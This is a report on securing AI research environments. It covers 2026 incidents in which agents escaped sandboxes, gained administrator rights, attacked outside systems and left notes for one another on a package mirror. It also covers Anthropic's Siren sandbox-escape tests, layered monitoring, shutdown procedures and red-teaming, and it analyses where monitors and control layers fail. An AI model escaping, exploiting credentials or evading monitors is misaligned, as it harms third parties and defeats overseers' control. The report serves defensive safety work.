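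- *Hardware.* Accelerators must be able to block the host from their memory, encrypt the links between them, resist tampering and refuse unsigned code. Developers have to agree these features with chipmakers before the design is final, because nobody can add them afterwards.
- *Staff.* Five sensitivity levels determine how deeply a company checks each employee and how closely it monitors them. Only people at the top level may enter the secure areas unescorted, always with at least two present, and the company screens them again every 13 months.

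Closing several gaps may require a government. Companies can't investigate job applicants the way a security service can, and Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private checks are good enough against a determined state. Only governments and their contractors can get the most highly certified US network encryptors. A company's own security chief would also approve its buildings, and the draft leaves open whether such internal approval means much.

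In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's study, goes further and proposes that US agencies test AI companies' systems every three months by attacking them with zero-days, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials. Pilot facilities for running models would come next, followed by government-owned data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. Nevo argues that companies suffer only part of the harm from a theft, and that the first to spend heavily on security falls behind its competitors. Even if SL5 proved too expensive, the outside attack tests would still help, since they are useful at any security level.

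The draft sets no number for the outgoing limit. It also includes no measures specifically against a misaligned model, though Thiergart and colleagues treat such a model as a kind of insider and expect later versions to address it. Many of the measures against states should also restrain a model.

### What developers claim and what outsiders can check

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections. It described more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. These included requiring two people to approve access to weights and setting early limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic said it expected to lower those limits over time until stealing a model unnoticed would be very hard. The announcement gave no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't apply the copying-time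 formula to them.

Nevo criticizes the two other leading developers. In version 2.0 of its safety framework, Google DeepMind planned only SL2, which doesn't cover insider threats, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo says that version 2 of OpenAI's framework committed the company to no concrete security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Companies revise these documents often, so the criticism may not apply to later versions.

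A framework also records what a company has promised, which can differ from what it does. OpenAI's 2024 account of its research environment said that several people had to approve access to stored weights, regardless of what its framework later left out. Conversely, a company might make a strong promise and carry it out badly.

None of these documents provides outside verification. RAND says its levels are neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so a company that claims to have reached SL3 is relying on its own assessment unless it brings in an outside assessor. The 2026 break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by outside researchers tested real defences, but as publicly described they didn't reach model weights, so they provide little evidence of how well the companies protect those weights.

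Under RAND's SL4, people working for the developer repeatedly try to steal the weights. An outside team could try to steal a dummy file that is as large as a real checkpoint and stored under the same controls. The developer could then publish how much of the file the team got out and how long staff took to notice, without revealing how its defences work.

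## Designing, monitoring and stopping risky experiments

Sandboxes, network rules and locked weight stores limit what a model can reach if it tries to escape. Whether it tries depends partly on the experiment. Researchers choose the model's task, time limit and instructions, and changing these usually takes less work than rebuilding a cluster.

### Tasks that no model could solve

ExploitGym states that some of its tasks may be impossible. When OpenAI checked after the July breach, it found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved, despite many attempts. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

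An agent normally stops once it has solved its task. If the task is impossible, the agent runs out of legitimate approaches with time left and starts trying things nobody suggested, such as finding out which other machines it can contact. OpenAI found this kind of probing especially common in training when a tool or connection the agent expected was missing or broken.

In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular update time on a local imitation of a social media site, but the site gave it no way to set the time. The agent searched its surroundings, found that its browser ran with administrator powers, used them to gain full control and changed the time. It earned a reward for this, which made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty tasks, but unstable infrastructure and small configuration mistakes make it hard to guarantee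 that every task in a huge training run has a proper solution.

Deleting the 198 unsolved tasks would also have a drawback, because some may be very hard but possible. If a model suddenly solved those, its developer would learn that attack skill had reached a new level. A better plan is to run the unsolved tasks separately, in small numbers and under the strictest isolation, until somebody demonstrates a solution.

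### Long runs and persistent models

OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum skill, so it let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board.

Some of this is arithmetic. If an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of trying something outside its task with each command, the chance that it does so at least once is about 10 percent over 100 commands and about 95 percent over 3,000. The chance per command probably also rises during a run, as the agent exhausts its legitimate options. Run length may also explain part of the 93 percent figure, because an agent that solves its task stops early, while one that doesn't can continue until it reaches its limit.

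OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions late in a long run, and that a model it had trained to remember them stayed aligned for longer. A rule given only once, at the start of a task, may therefore have little effect many hours later, so the harness should repeat it during the run.

The model behind most of the July activity had been trained to be highly persistent, and it rarely gave up on any task. OpenAI hasn't published the agents' prompt, so outsiders can't tell whether it also included an instruction to keep going. An instruction never to give up would increase the risk, because it would rule out the only safe response to an impossible task, which is to stop and report the problem.

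### Writing a safer task

Before giving a task to any model, a developer can run a known solution in the same sandbox, with the same tools and network rules. This would have exposed the two tasks in May that depended on files the agents couldn't reach. Tasks with no known solution can't be checked this way, so they need a time limit and a way for the agent to stop.

The scoring should make stopping worthwhile. Suppose a scorer gives one point for a solution and nothing otherwise. An agent with no legitimate way to succeed, but a 2 percent chance of finding the answer somewhere it shouldn't look, gets a higher average score by looking there. If the scorer also gives 0.1 points for stopping and describing the obstacle, stopping scores higher on average. But stopping also scores higher on any solvable task where the agent has less than a 10 percent chance of success, so models may give up on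 problems they could occasionally solve. Developers can accept this more easily in ordinary training than in a test of maximum skill.

Time limits involve a similar trade-off, since a short run can understate what a model can do. A developer can give every task a short first run and extend only the runs where the agent is making progress. The developer should monitor the extended runs more closely. An agent that has stopped making progress and begun listing other machines on the network will probably use any extra time to probe further.

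The wording of a task also matters. Anthropic removed different parts of the prompts in its Siren tests and measured the effect. Phrases about searching thoroughly or about permissions may have encouraged models to look outside their sandboxes, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropicが「わざとセキュリティの甘いサンドボックスにAIを配置して行動を観察する」というセキュリティ評価手法「Siren」について解説*. A researcher who writes "search everywhere" probably means every folder in the workspace, and should write that instead.

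### Attacks that nobody asked for

Even when a task is well designed, models may overstep without being told to. Two sets of tests in the autumn of 2026 measured how often they did so under artificial conditions.

AISI tested a version of GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse switched off. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the victim will later install. Astra completed an unrequested attack of this kind on targets outside its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The attacks were simulated, so the percentages don't estimate how often the public version would attack a real supplier. The increase is still worrying, because a developer that replaces Sol with Astra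 in an unchanged test may get several times as many attacks.

Anthropic's Siren test measures what a model does when its sandbox has a security flaw. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes more than 1,700 scenarios built on deliberately weakened sandboxes. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) reports 26 different sandboxes, ranging from light isolation to full virtual machines. Each sandbox has an easily found configuration mistake or publicly known flaw, so the test measures the model's choices more than its skill.

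The model gets a routine system-administration job inside a sandbox, and in some scenarios it can't finish the job without leaving. Bait placed outside the sandbox, such as a file, a credential or an imitation internet service, would help it finish. The prompt may stress urgency or thoroughness, but never gives permission to leave. A second, secure sandbox surrounds both the first one and the bait, so a model that gets out of the first can't reach real systems.

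Siren measures three outcomes: looking or trying to get outside, using the bait, and "misaligned use", meaning use of the bait that no reasonable reading of the task allows. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 reached outside in 21 to 32 percent of scenarios but showed misaligned use in only 0.6 to 1.6 percent. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports misaligned use of 12.7 percent for the older Mythos 5.1 and 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. In a typical case, the agent read a credential outside the sandbox and used it to run a command, convinced that its task allowed this.

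The first outcome matters more for a research environment than Anthropic's emphasis on the third suggests. If a developer's rule is that test code never leaves its sandbox, the developer has to count every time it does as a breach, even if the model does nothing bad outside.

### What the Siren rates can predict

Siren's rates apply only when a hole exists and the model can easily find it. To estimate misuse in practice, a developer also needs to know how often that happens. Suppose a developer runs 50,000 agents and one in 1,000 finds a usable hole. Those 50 encounters would lead to an average of 0.5 cases of misuse at a rate of 1 percent, or about 13 at Mythos 5's rate. If a more capable model finds a hole in one run out of 20, even the 1 percent rate produces 25 cases, so incidents can increase even when behaviour improves. Kaviani expects models to keep finding new flaws as companies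 strengthen their systems, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

The four newer models also mentioned that the scenario might be a test in 43 to 67 percent of cases, and the two older models did so in 29 and 36 percent. Anthropic doesn't know whether recognizing a possible test made the newer models behave more carefully.

A rough bound suggests that suspicion can't explain all of the improvement. Sonnet 5.5 expressed suspicion most often, in 67 percent of scenarios. Even if its misuse rate was the highest of the four, 1.6 percent, and all its misuse fell in the other 33 percent of scenarios, the rate there would be about 5 percent, still far below the 25.8 percent for Mythos 5. The calculation fails if models often suspect a test without writing it down.

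Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to training that discourages crossing boundaries, but says this doesn't fully explain the result for Mythos 5.2. The company designed the test, trained the models and published the results, so it would be valuable for an outside group to repeat the test.

### Clear rules and a way to report

Anthropic then added six rules and a description of the sandbox to the model's instructions. The rules forbid the model to read the host's files outside its workspace, use credentials unrelated to its task or send data to unapproved destinations. They also require it to stop and report when the task needs access it doesn't have.

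These instructions reduced attempts to reach outside by 68 to 96 percent. Written rules help most with models that already behave fairly well. With the rules, the four newer models reached outside in about 2 percent of scenarios or fewer, but Mythos 5 still did so in almost a quarter. Given the size of the reductions, Clubic's figures imply that Mythos 5 had reached outside in roughly three quarters of scenarios or more without the rules.

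In another experiment, Anthropic gave the models a tool for reporting a hole in the sandbox to the people who run it. With this tool, the share of scenarios in which the models reached outside the sandbox fell by 7 to 33 percentage points. A second tool showed whether another model had already reported the hole. With both tools, the newer models reached outside in 1.1 to 10 percent of scenarios.

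A reporting tool gives an agent a useful alternative to exploiting what it finds. In May, OpenAI's agents had no official place to report a broken task, as far as the company's account shows, and they wrote notes to each other on the package mirror. Reports from agents would also help the security team find vulnerabilities, provided someone reads them.

Anthropic also combined the rules and reporting tools with *auto mode*, a check on each command before it runs. Misaligned use fell to zero for five of the six models and to 0.1 percent for Mythos 5. The Free Press Journal reports that two models completed about 9 percent fewer tasks as a result. If the scenarios were independent, zero cases in 1,700 would still be compatible with a true rate of almost 0.2 percent under the same conditions.

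These measures don't make it safe to leave the security hole open. According to *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), Anthropic stresses that the measures don't replace proper configuration and patching. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. A test of maximum attack skill may require instructions that encourage attacks, which makes it harder for the model to tell permitted targets from forbidden ones. The rules for such a test should therefore name the permitted targets.

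### Monitoring in layers

Monitoring covers cases where the task, the instructions and the sandbox have all failed. No single kind of monitor captures everything an agent does, so developers combine several.

| Layer | What it watches | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host and network sensors | Connections, new access rights, calls to identity systems | Does not rely on the model's own account of events | Attack traffic can look normal during a hacking test |
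| Decoys | Fake files, credentials and services that no task needs | Few false alarms | An agent may never touch one |
| Review of actions | The whole sequence of commands and results | Can connect steps that look harmless one by one | Needs a complete and accurate record |
| Review of stated reasoning | What the model writes before it acts | Can reveal a plan before the model carries it out | The model may not write the plan down |
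| Detectors inside the model | The numbers that the model computes for each token | Fast enough to run all the time | May miss behaviour unlike the examples used to build them |

OpenAI already had sensors in July and is now adding more on individual machines, along with decoys and automatic probes that regularly check whether the controls still work. It had also already reviewed some models' reasoning, but mainly where employees used models for internal coding. That review did not cover all the training runs and tests in which models could use tools.

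OpenAI's new system runs detectors inside the model at every token and passes anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events, looking for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires the system for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires the system whenever Astra uses tools.

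Monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. Monitoring in stages keeps it down. As a simplified example, suppose the detectors add 1 percent to the computing power needed to run a model and pass on 2 percent of its activity, and the investigators use nine times as much computing power on that activity as the model did. Monitoring then adds 1 + 2 × 9, or 19 percent. Sending everything to the investigators would add 900 percent.

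According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing power it monitors. The overhead across the whole company could therefore be well below 20 percent. Even 20 percent looks modest compared with OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training after the breach.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has made a similar change. In July, it took three days to notice its agents' attacks on real targets. It then paused its highest-risk cyber tests and, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, began monitoring tests while they run. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI has also reconsidered the design of its tests. By 1 October, it could resume most of its evaluations.

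Searching the records afterwards is a poor substitute for monitoring experiments as they run, because it comes too late to prevent damage and can miss cases if the list of runs is incomplete. In July, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cyber test, and found three break-ins. The search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. These contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic identified only in August, while it was collecting transcripts for METR.

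### How much warning monitoring would give

OpenAI claims that its current system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents reached the internet on 8 July, the break-in began on 11 July, and the agents were very open in their reasoning about what they were doing.

But OpenAI had studied the July records and used what it learned to improve its detection of the same kinds of behaviour, so it would be surprising if the new system missed that behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the system's builders had never seen. The system has since had one success outside the July records, when a second model detected the name lookups of 20 September.

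An early alarm also helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's sensors gave two weeks' warning on 27 June, but staff let the run continue.

Developers can't count on future models to be as open in their reasoning. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has acknowledged limits to monitoring a model's reasoning, and the company has found newer models' reasoning harder to monitor. Penalising a model during training for what it writes in its reasoning may make this worse, because the model could learn to write less while still behaving the same way. Actions are harder to hide than plans, so sensors and decoys should become more important as reasoning becomes less informative.

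Decoys have limits too. Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that in November 2026 tests by Irregular, capable agents with few safeguards usually learned to get around a simple tripwire. Alarms should go to staff without telling the agent what set them off. An untriggered decoy doesn't prove that an agent stayed within bounds.

Counting alarms can also mislead. In one training run that contributed to the July model, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly constant, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply. Monitors therefore need to grade what they find by severity.

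Layered monitors catch attacks the others miss only if they use different evidence. Suppose three monitors each miss a fifth of attacks. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent of attacks. But an agent that can falsify a transcript may get past all three if they all read that transcript. At least one monitor should take its evidence from outside the sandbox, where the agent can't edit the record.

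### Who stops a run, and how fast

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system finding something worrying. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. The teams then have another 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

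This reverses the burden of proof, because staff now need a reason to let a run continue, not a reason to stop it.

Together, the two periods can still last up to an hour from the first detection. In June, agents created two administrator accounts in 22 minutes. Half an hour is too long to decide what to do about a model that has just gained control of its host, though it may be fast enough for one that is cheating on a coding task.

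For the most dangerous events, the system should pause the run automatically and let people decide whether to restart it. OpenAI does something similar with a monitor that follows a model's whole run and can pause the session when the model seems to be getting around a limit. The user can resume the session after a false alarm. In a research environment, only a few unambiguous events should trigger an automatic pause, such as new administrator rights on a host, use of a decoy credential or traffic to an unapproved destination.

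Researchers' tolerance for automatic pauses depends on how often those pauses are false alarms. If a developer runs 20,000 agents a day and the system wrongly pauses one in 2,000, staff have ten false alarms to clear every day. At half an hour each, that takes five hours of the on-call team's time. Researchers may then press for a less sensitive setting. Pausing a run without deleting it makes false alarms less disruptive, because the agent can continue where it stopped, and it preserves evidence if the alarm is real.

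The rule also has to cover unanswered pages, because otherwise the run continues when nobody responds. OpenAI's agents did most of their work at Hugging Face on a weekend, when that company's monitoring failed to alert the staff on call. In August, OpenAI was still building a system to end evaluations automatically if paged staff didn't respond within a short time.

A simple remedy is to give each high-risk run a permission that expires after, say, ten minutes unless a separate service renews it. A severe alarm stops the renewals until a person clears it. The run also stops if the monitoring service breaks down or an intruder disables it, which an ordinary off switch doesn't guarantee. The renewal service must be out of reach of the agents and of any administrator account on their cluster. A fault in the service would, however, interrupt harmless work.

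The staff member on call should be able to stop a run without asking the researcher who owns it, because that researcher may lose days of work and so has a reason to hope the alarm is false. OpenAI plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restarting requires more caution than stopping, since agents escaped again within about a day of OpenAI's restart on 7 July. After the breach, OpenAI required a separate decision for each workload and did not automatically clear even lower-risk cyber tests.

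Agents that share a message board can continue each other's work, so stopping one run may not be enough. Responders may have to halt every run that uses the same test or the same model. OpenAI reported that all workloads of the research model's family had been shut down by 23 July, but it found another copy still in use and stopped it on 29 July. It is now developing tools to find and halt runs by workload, agent type or task, which depend on an accurate list of what is running where.

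An agent can also leave working programs behind. At Hugging Face, a script on the compromised machines checked for new commands every five seconds, and stopping the model at OpenAI would not alone have removed the script. Responders therefore have to revoke the credentials the run used or found, disconnect the machines it reached and warn the owners of any outside systems involved.

The Insider reported in the autumn that OpenAI had introduced Control Room, a system that can stop a model in 35 seconds. That speed is useful, but it doesn't shorten the time staff take to notice an alarm and reach a decision. The Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures and making sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. Some shutdown drills should be held without warning at night or on a weekend, and at least one should check what happens when nobody answers the page.

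## A security baseline by level of risk

Several organisations have published lists of security measures that an AI developer could adopt. None covers a whole research environment, and most are designed to stop human attackers. A developer has to combine the lists and fill the gaps with lessons from the tests and break-ins of 2026.

### What the published baselines cover

RAND's guide to baseline controls is the easiest place to start. For the design of an AI system, RAND recommends network segmentation, multifactor authentication, role-based access, encryption, a secrets manager and log backups that nobody can alter. The design list doesn't include confining code that a model writes. For cloud training environments, RAND recommends firewalls, intrusion detection and network segmentation, and gives a general instruction to "harden" the systems.

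NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, is far more thorough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a gap analysis by a US think tank, compares it and other common standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models. The Foundation concludes that many existing controls are still essential, but that nobody designed the standards for AI training. Its gaps include:

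- *Checkpoints.* Developers save them so that a training run can restart after a fault, but each one is also a portable copy of the model. Existing standards don't do enough to protect them from tampering or theft.
- *Traffic between accelerators.* Ordinary defences inspect data as it crosses a boundary. In a training cluster, huge volumes of data move between accelerators over links that have no inspection point.
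- *The management plane*, meaning the systems that start machines, install firmware and assign jobs. An intruder who takes over one of these can often go on to control much of the cluster.

The Foundation advises developers to start from NIST's controls for high-impact systems and add an overlay for AI. NIST (2026) lists such overlays among its projects, and the draft SL5 standard is an overlay for the highest level of protection. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the think tank IAPS, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres.

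The Foundation's main attackers are foreign states and insiders. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the US cyber defence agency CISA published guidance that covers models that attack their own surroundings. It lists ten practices for training and testing "super intelligence", the US government's term. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". They recommend single-use machines, a monitored gateway that allows connections only to a short list of destinations, monitors that agents can't touch, and automatic shutdown. According to the National Law Review's summary, the practices don't specify a minimum kind of sandbox or a time limit for stopping a run.

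The agencies also define a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's limits. The definition excludes cases where an outsider has tricked or trained the agent to misbehave. A developer that counts only control incidents would therefore miss the combined attack in which somebody poisons the training data, and should record such an attack as an ordinary security incident.

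The UK's AISI published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October. It describes the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need and how AISI will work with industry to develop them.

### Which rules bind a developer

Very little of this is compulsory for a private company. US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53, but companies do so only by choice or under contract. The advice from RAND, the Foundation, AISI and the three US agencies is voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, which are promises the companies wrote themselves. The National Law Review expects the ten US practices to become the benchmark for judging whether a developer behaved reasonably, so ignoring them could expose a developer to legal liability.

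The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, and those who sign it state which attackers their security should stop. California's frontier AI act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework.

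Both laws may have limited effect on a research environment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses both, applies the company's risk process to released models. It covers internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around oversight. The model behind most of the July breach was unreleased, so whether the framework would apply to a similar model depends on which cases those are.

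Stricter rules may follow. The UK government plans to amend a cyber security bill to cover loss of control over AI and the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. In the US, OpenAI supports mandatory national requirements based on what a model can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

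### Three levels

The baseline depends on the model's skill and on what a failure would expose, not on the company's size. Each level includes the protections of the levels before it. Every entry either cites its source or begins with "inferred", which means the rule follows from the incidents and tests of 2026 rather than from a published list. The source label "US agencies" refers to the ten practices from October.

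| | Level 1: ordinary experiments with weak or public models | Level 2: agents that run code on capable models | Level 3: cyber tests with safeguards off, or storage of frontier weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Inferred: a container without special rights for code that people wrote; gVisor if the model chooses the commands | Inferred: gVisor for routine coding; a virtual machine for tasks that need special rights, or for a model more capable than those already tested | Inferred: a virtual machine on a host that does nothing else. US agencies: single-use infrastructure |
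| Network | RAND: a separate network segment. Inferred: downloads from listed sites only | US agencies: listed destinations, through a monitored gateway. Inferred: a package store that can't pass requests on | OpenAI: no live internet in frontier training. Inferred: the same for tests, with written exceptions |
| Credentials | RAND: multifactor login, rights by role, keys in a secret manager | US agencies: only the access that the task needs. Inferred: one token per run, which expires within an hour | Inferred: two people approve any use of signing keys by staff and any lasting administrator rights |
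| Weight storage | RAND: encryption and access controls. Inferred: a fingerprint check on downloaded weights | RAND's SL2: weights on servers, never on laptops. Inferred: no path from the sandbox to the weight store | Foundation for American Innovation: checkpoint storage treated as a high-privilege system. RAND's SL4: a hardware limit on outgoing data |
| Monitoring | RAND: logs that nobody can alter | US agencies: monitors on the model, the harness, the host and the network | US agencies: decoys. Inferred: a person on watch while a test runs |
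| Stopping | Inferred: a time limit and a spending limit on every run | OpenAI: a pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | US agencies: automatic shutdown, and a pause for similar agents. Inferred: a stop if nobody answers the alarm |

Level 1 is close to ordinary hardening. After the summer's incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) repeated that these fundamentals are essential, but added that detecting an incident afterwards will not be enough. The monitoring and stopping rules at levels 2 and 3 are meant to work during a run.

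A job belongs at the highest level that any part of it requires. A capable public model that writes and runs its own commands is therefore at level 2, even though anyone can download it.

The same rule applies to shared services. The first agents to misuse OpenAI's package mirror were not taking a cyber test, but agents that were taking one used the same mirror later. If work at different levels can reach the same package store, the store needs the protection required for the highest of those levels. Running a separate store for each level is usually simpler.

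### A ten-person laboratory and a frontier developer

Suppose a ten-person laboratory studies why coding agents make mistakes. Its statistics and small training runs belong at level 1, and its agents at level 2. The lab can rent a virtual machine for each batch of runs, allow downloads from only a few sites, and delete the machine afterwards. It should set the network rules in its cloud account, not inside the virtual machine. If it rents access to its models, it has no weights to store.

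The laboratory can start from existing tools. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* provides tools for running agents' commands in sandboxes. AISI also publishes an engineering playbook, with links to open-source code, for individual researchers and teams of any size. Users can adopt one part without the rest.

But if the same ten people download a strong open-weight model, train away its refusals and measure how well it breaks into software, their work moves to level 3.

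A frontier developer has work at all three levels and first needs to find out which models it is running. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on models that companies use internally, lists several kinds that may never be fully evaluated, including versions without safeguards, models that researchers have deliberately trained to cheat or deceive, and versions tuned to bring out a dangerous skill. The essay proposes an inventory of every internal model and an automatic process for picking out those that need closer study, based on what each model can do, which systems it can reach, and what a thief or the model itself could do with that access.

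For the riskier internal models, the essay proposes protection against at least OC4 attackers, which RAND illustrates with routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups. It estimates that frontier companies are at about SL3, one level below that. The estimate is one writer's judgement, but if it is roughly right, even the leading companies don't yet meet level 3 of the table.

A frontier developer can't inspect the traffic between accelerators, so it should put the security boundary around the whole cluster and run only jobs of the same risk level inside. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends giving the management plane the strictest protection of any network. The management plane includes the small controllers on each server's circuit board that let administrators operate the machine remotely. Leaving those controllers on the office network would be a serious gap, even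 if the developer had secured its sandboxes.

### Why the layers must be independent

Suppose an agent faces a sandbox, a network boundary and an automatic stop, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a shared fault that disables all three, such as a stolen administrator account that controls them, the chance of complete failure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1 percent. Almost all of that risk comes from the shared fault, so strengthening the sandbox would barely reduce it.

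Repeated attempts raise the chance of a breach. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt gets through every layer when each layer fails one time in ten.

| Attempts | Three layers | Three layers and a 5% shared fault | Five layers | Five layers and a 5% shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.001% | 5.0% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 0.05% | 5.0% |
| 1,200 | 70% | 71% | 1.2% | 6.1% |

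About 1,200 agents used the message board at OpenAI in July. Three mediocre layers are too weak against that many attempts, even if the layers are independent. Adding two more cuts the risk from 70 percent to 1.2 percent if all five are independent, but only to about 6 percent if they have the shared fault, so a developer has to both add layers and remove the faults they share.

If the developer also halts all related runs after 50 attempts, the chance that at least one attempt gets past all three independent layers falls from about 70 percent to about 5 percent.

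These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, that no attempt affects another, and that the shared fault is present for all attempts or for none. They also count one successful attempt as a complete failure, which is reasonable when agents share what they learn, because the first to get out can tell the others how.

Treating attempts as independent is also too optimistic when agents share what they learn. Suppose each agent that fails leaves a note, so that the next one can start at the layer where it stopped. If nine agents fail at each layer on average before one gets past it, three layers stop an average of 27 agents before one gets out. Without the notes, it would take 1,000 agents on average. This assumes that holes stay open and that every agent reads the notes, which is roughly what happened on OpenAI's mirror for several weeks. Preventing agents from leaving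 messages for one another may therefore improve security more than adding another barrier.

Attacks on models' own safeguards follow a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2025), which summarises the International AI Safety Report, reports that attackers using hidden malicious instructions succeed about 50 percent of the time when given ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed less than 7 percent of the time. In other tests, layered filters failed when attackers wrote prompts to defeat each filter in turn. These tests involved prompts, not sandbox escapes, so the rates don't apply to escapes, but they show how quickly a low success rate per attempt can add up.

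To make layers independent, a developer should give them separate administrator accounts, separate credentials and, where possible, software from different suppliers. Monitoring models should also be independent, because a monitor that shares its training with the model it watches may have the same blind spots. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns that the two might also collude. The US agencies advise operators to verify key facts about an incident with people and with models from a different family than the one that caused it.

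### Testing the controls continuously

Developers can only guess a layer's failure rate until somebody attacks it. OpenAI now runs teams of its strongest models that continuously try to reach the live internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents that should be isolated from them. Each of these goals tests a security invariant. A developer could add other goals, such as reading a dummy file in the weight store or using one run's token from another run's machine.

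OpenAI's September guidelines for training, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, propose using checkpoints from current training runs for this work, after a safety analysis. An older model might miss a vulnerability that a current one would find. The guidelines also extend the attacks to every service a model could touch during training, including the internet cache.

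Such a red team could cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the US agencies therefore recommend using AI systems as attackers only where an out-of-scope action couldn't harm critical systems. In practice, a developer needs a copy of the environment that contains no real secrets and has another boundary around it.

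A developer can't rely on even a long series of failed test attacks to show that a service with an internet connection is safe. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1 percent per attempt, and at that rate at least one of 1,200 agents would almost certainly get through. To keep the total risk from 1,200 agents below 1 percent, each attempt must succeed less than about once in 120,000 times, and showing that by testing alone would take roughly 360,000 failed attempts. Removing the connection and checking that it stays removed gives much better evidence of safety.

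Red teams also need testing. A developer can plant ten known weaknesses in the copied environment and count how many the team finds. If it finds eight, it probably misses about a fifth of similar ones. If a model does the red-teaming, it might deliberately hold back. Planted weaknesses could reveal that too, provided the model can't tell them from the others.

Monitors need the same treatment. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that OpenAI sends a random 5 percent of the activity that its first detectors consider harmless to a second reviewer. If the reviewer finds two real problems in that sample, the detectors probably missed about 40 in total. Frontier training runs go straight to the reviewer.

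When OpenAI replayed the July records through its new monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. During the real escape on 20 September, the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later.

The US agencies suggest such replays as one check before operators restart agents after an incident. But a replay tests only the old route. On 7 July, OpenAI's repaired mirror would probably have blocked a replay of the June attack, so the check would have passed. Agents got out through a different flaw the next day. Operators should also have a red team search for new routes before restarting agents.

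Nearly all of these results come from the company that built the controls. OpenAI has published no independent tests of Control Room, its system for stopping research jobs, and no figures on how often it has used the system or stopped a job by mistake, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. The US agencies recommend independent external auditors, and AISI already has a team that attacks the internal monitors of frontier companies. Auditors should be able to start a harmless simulated attack without warning the on-call staff, because an announced test shows only how staff respond when they expect one.

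### Safety cases for training

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The aviation and nuclear power industries use safety cases. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for writing them for reinforcement learning, with sections on alignment, containment and monitoring.

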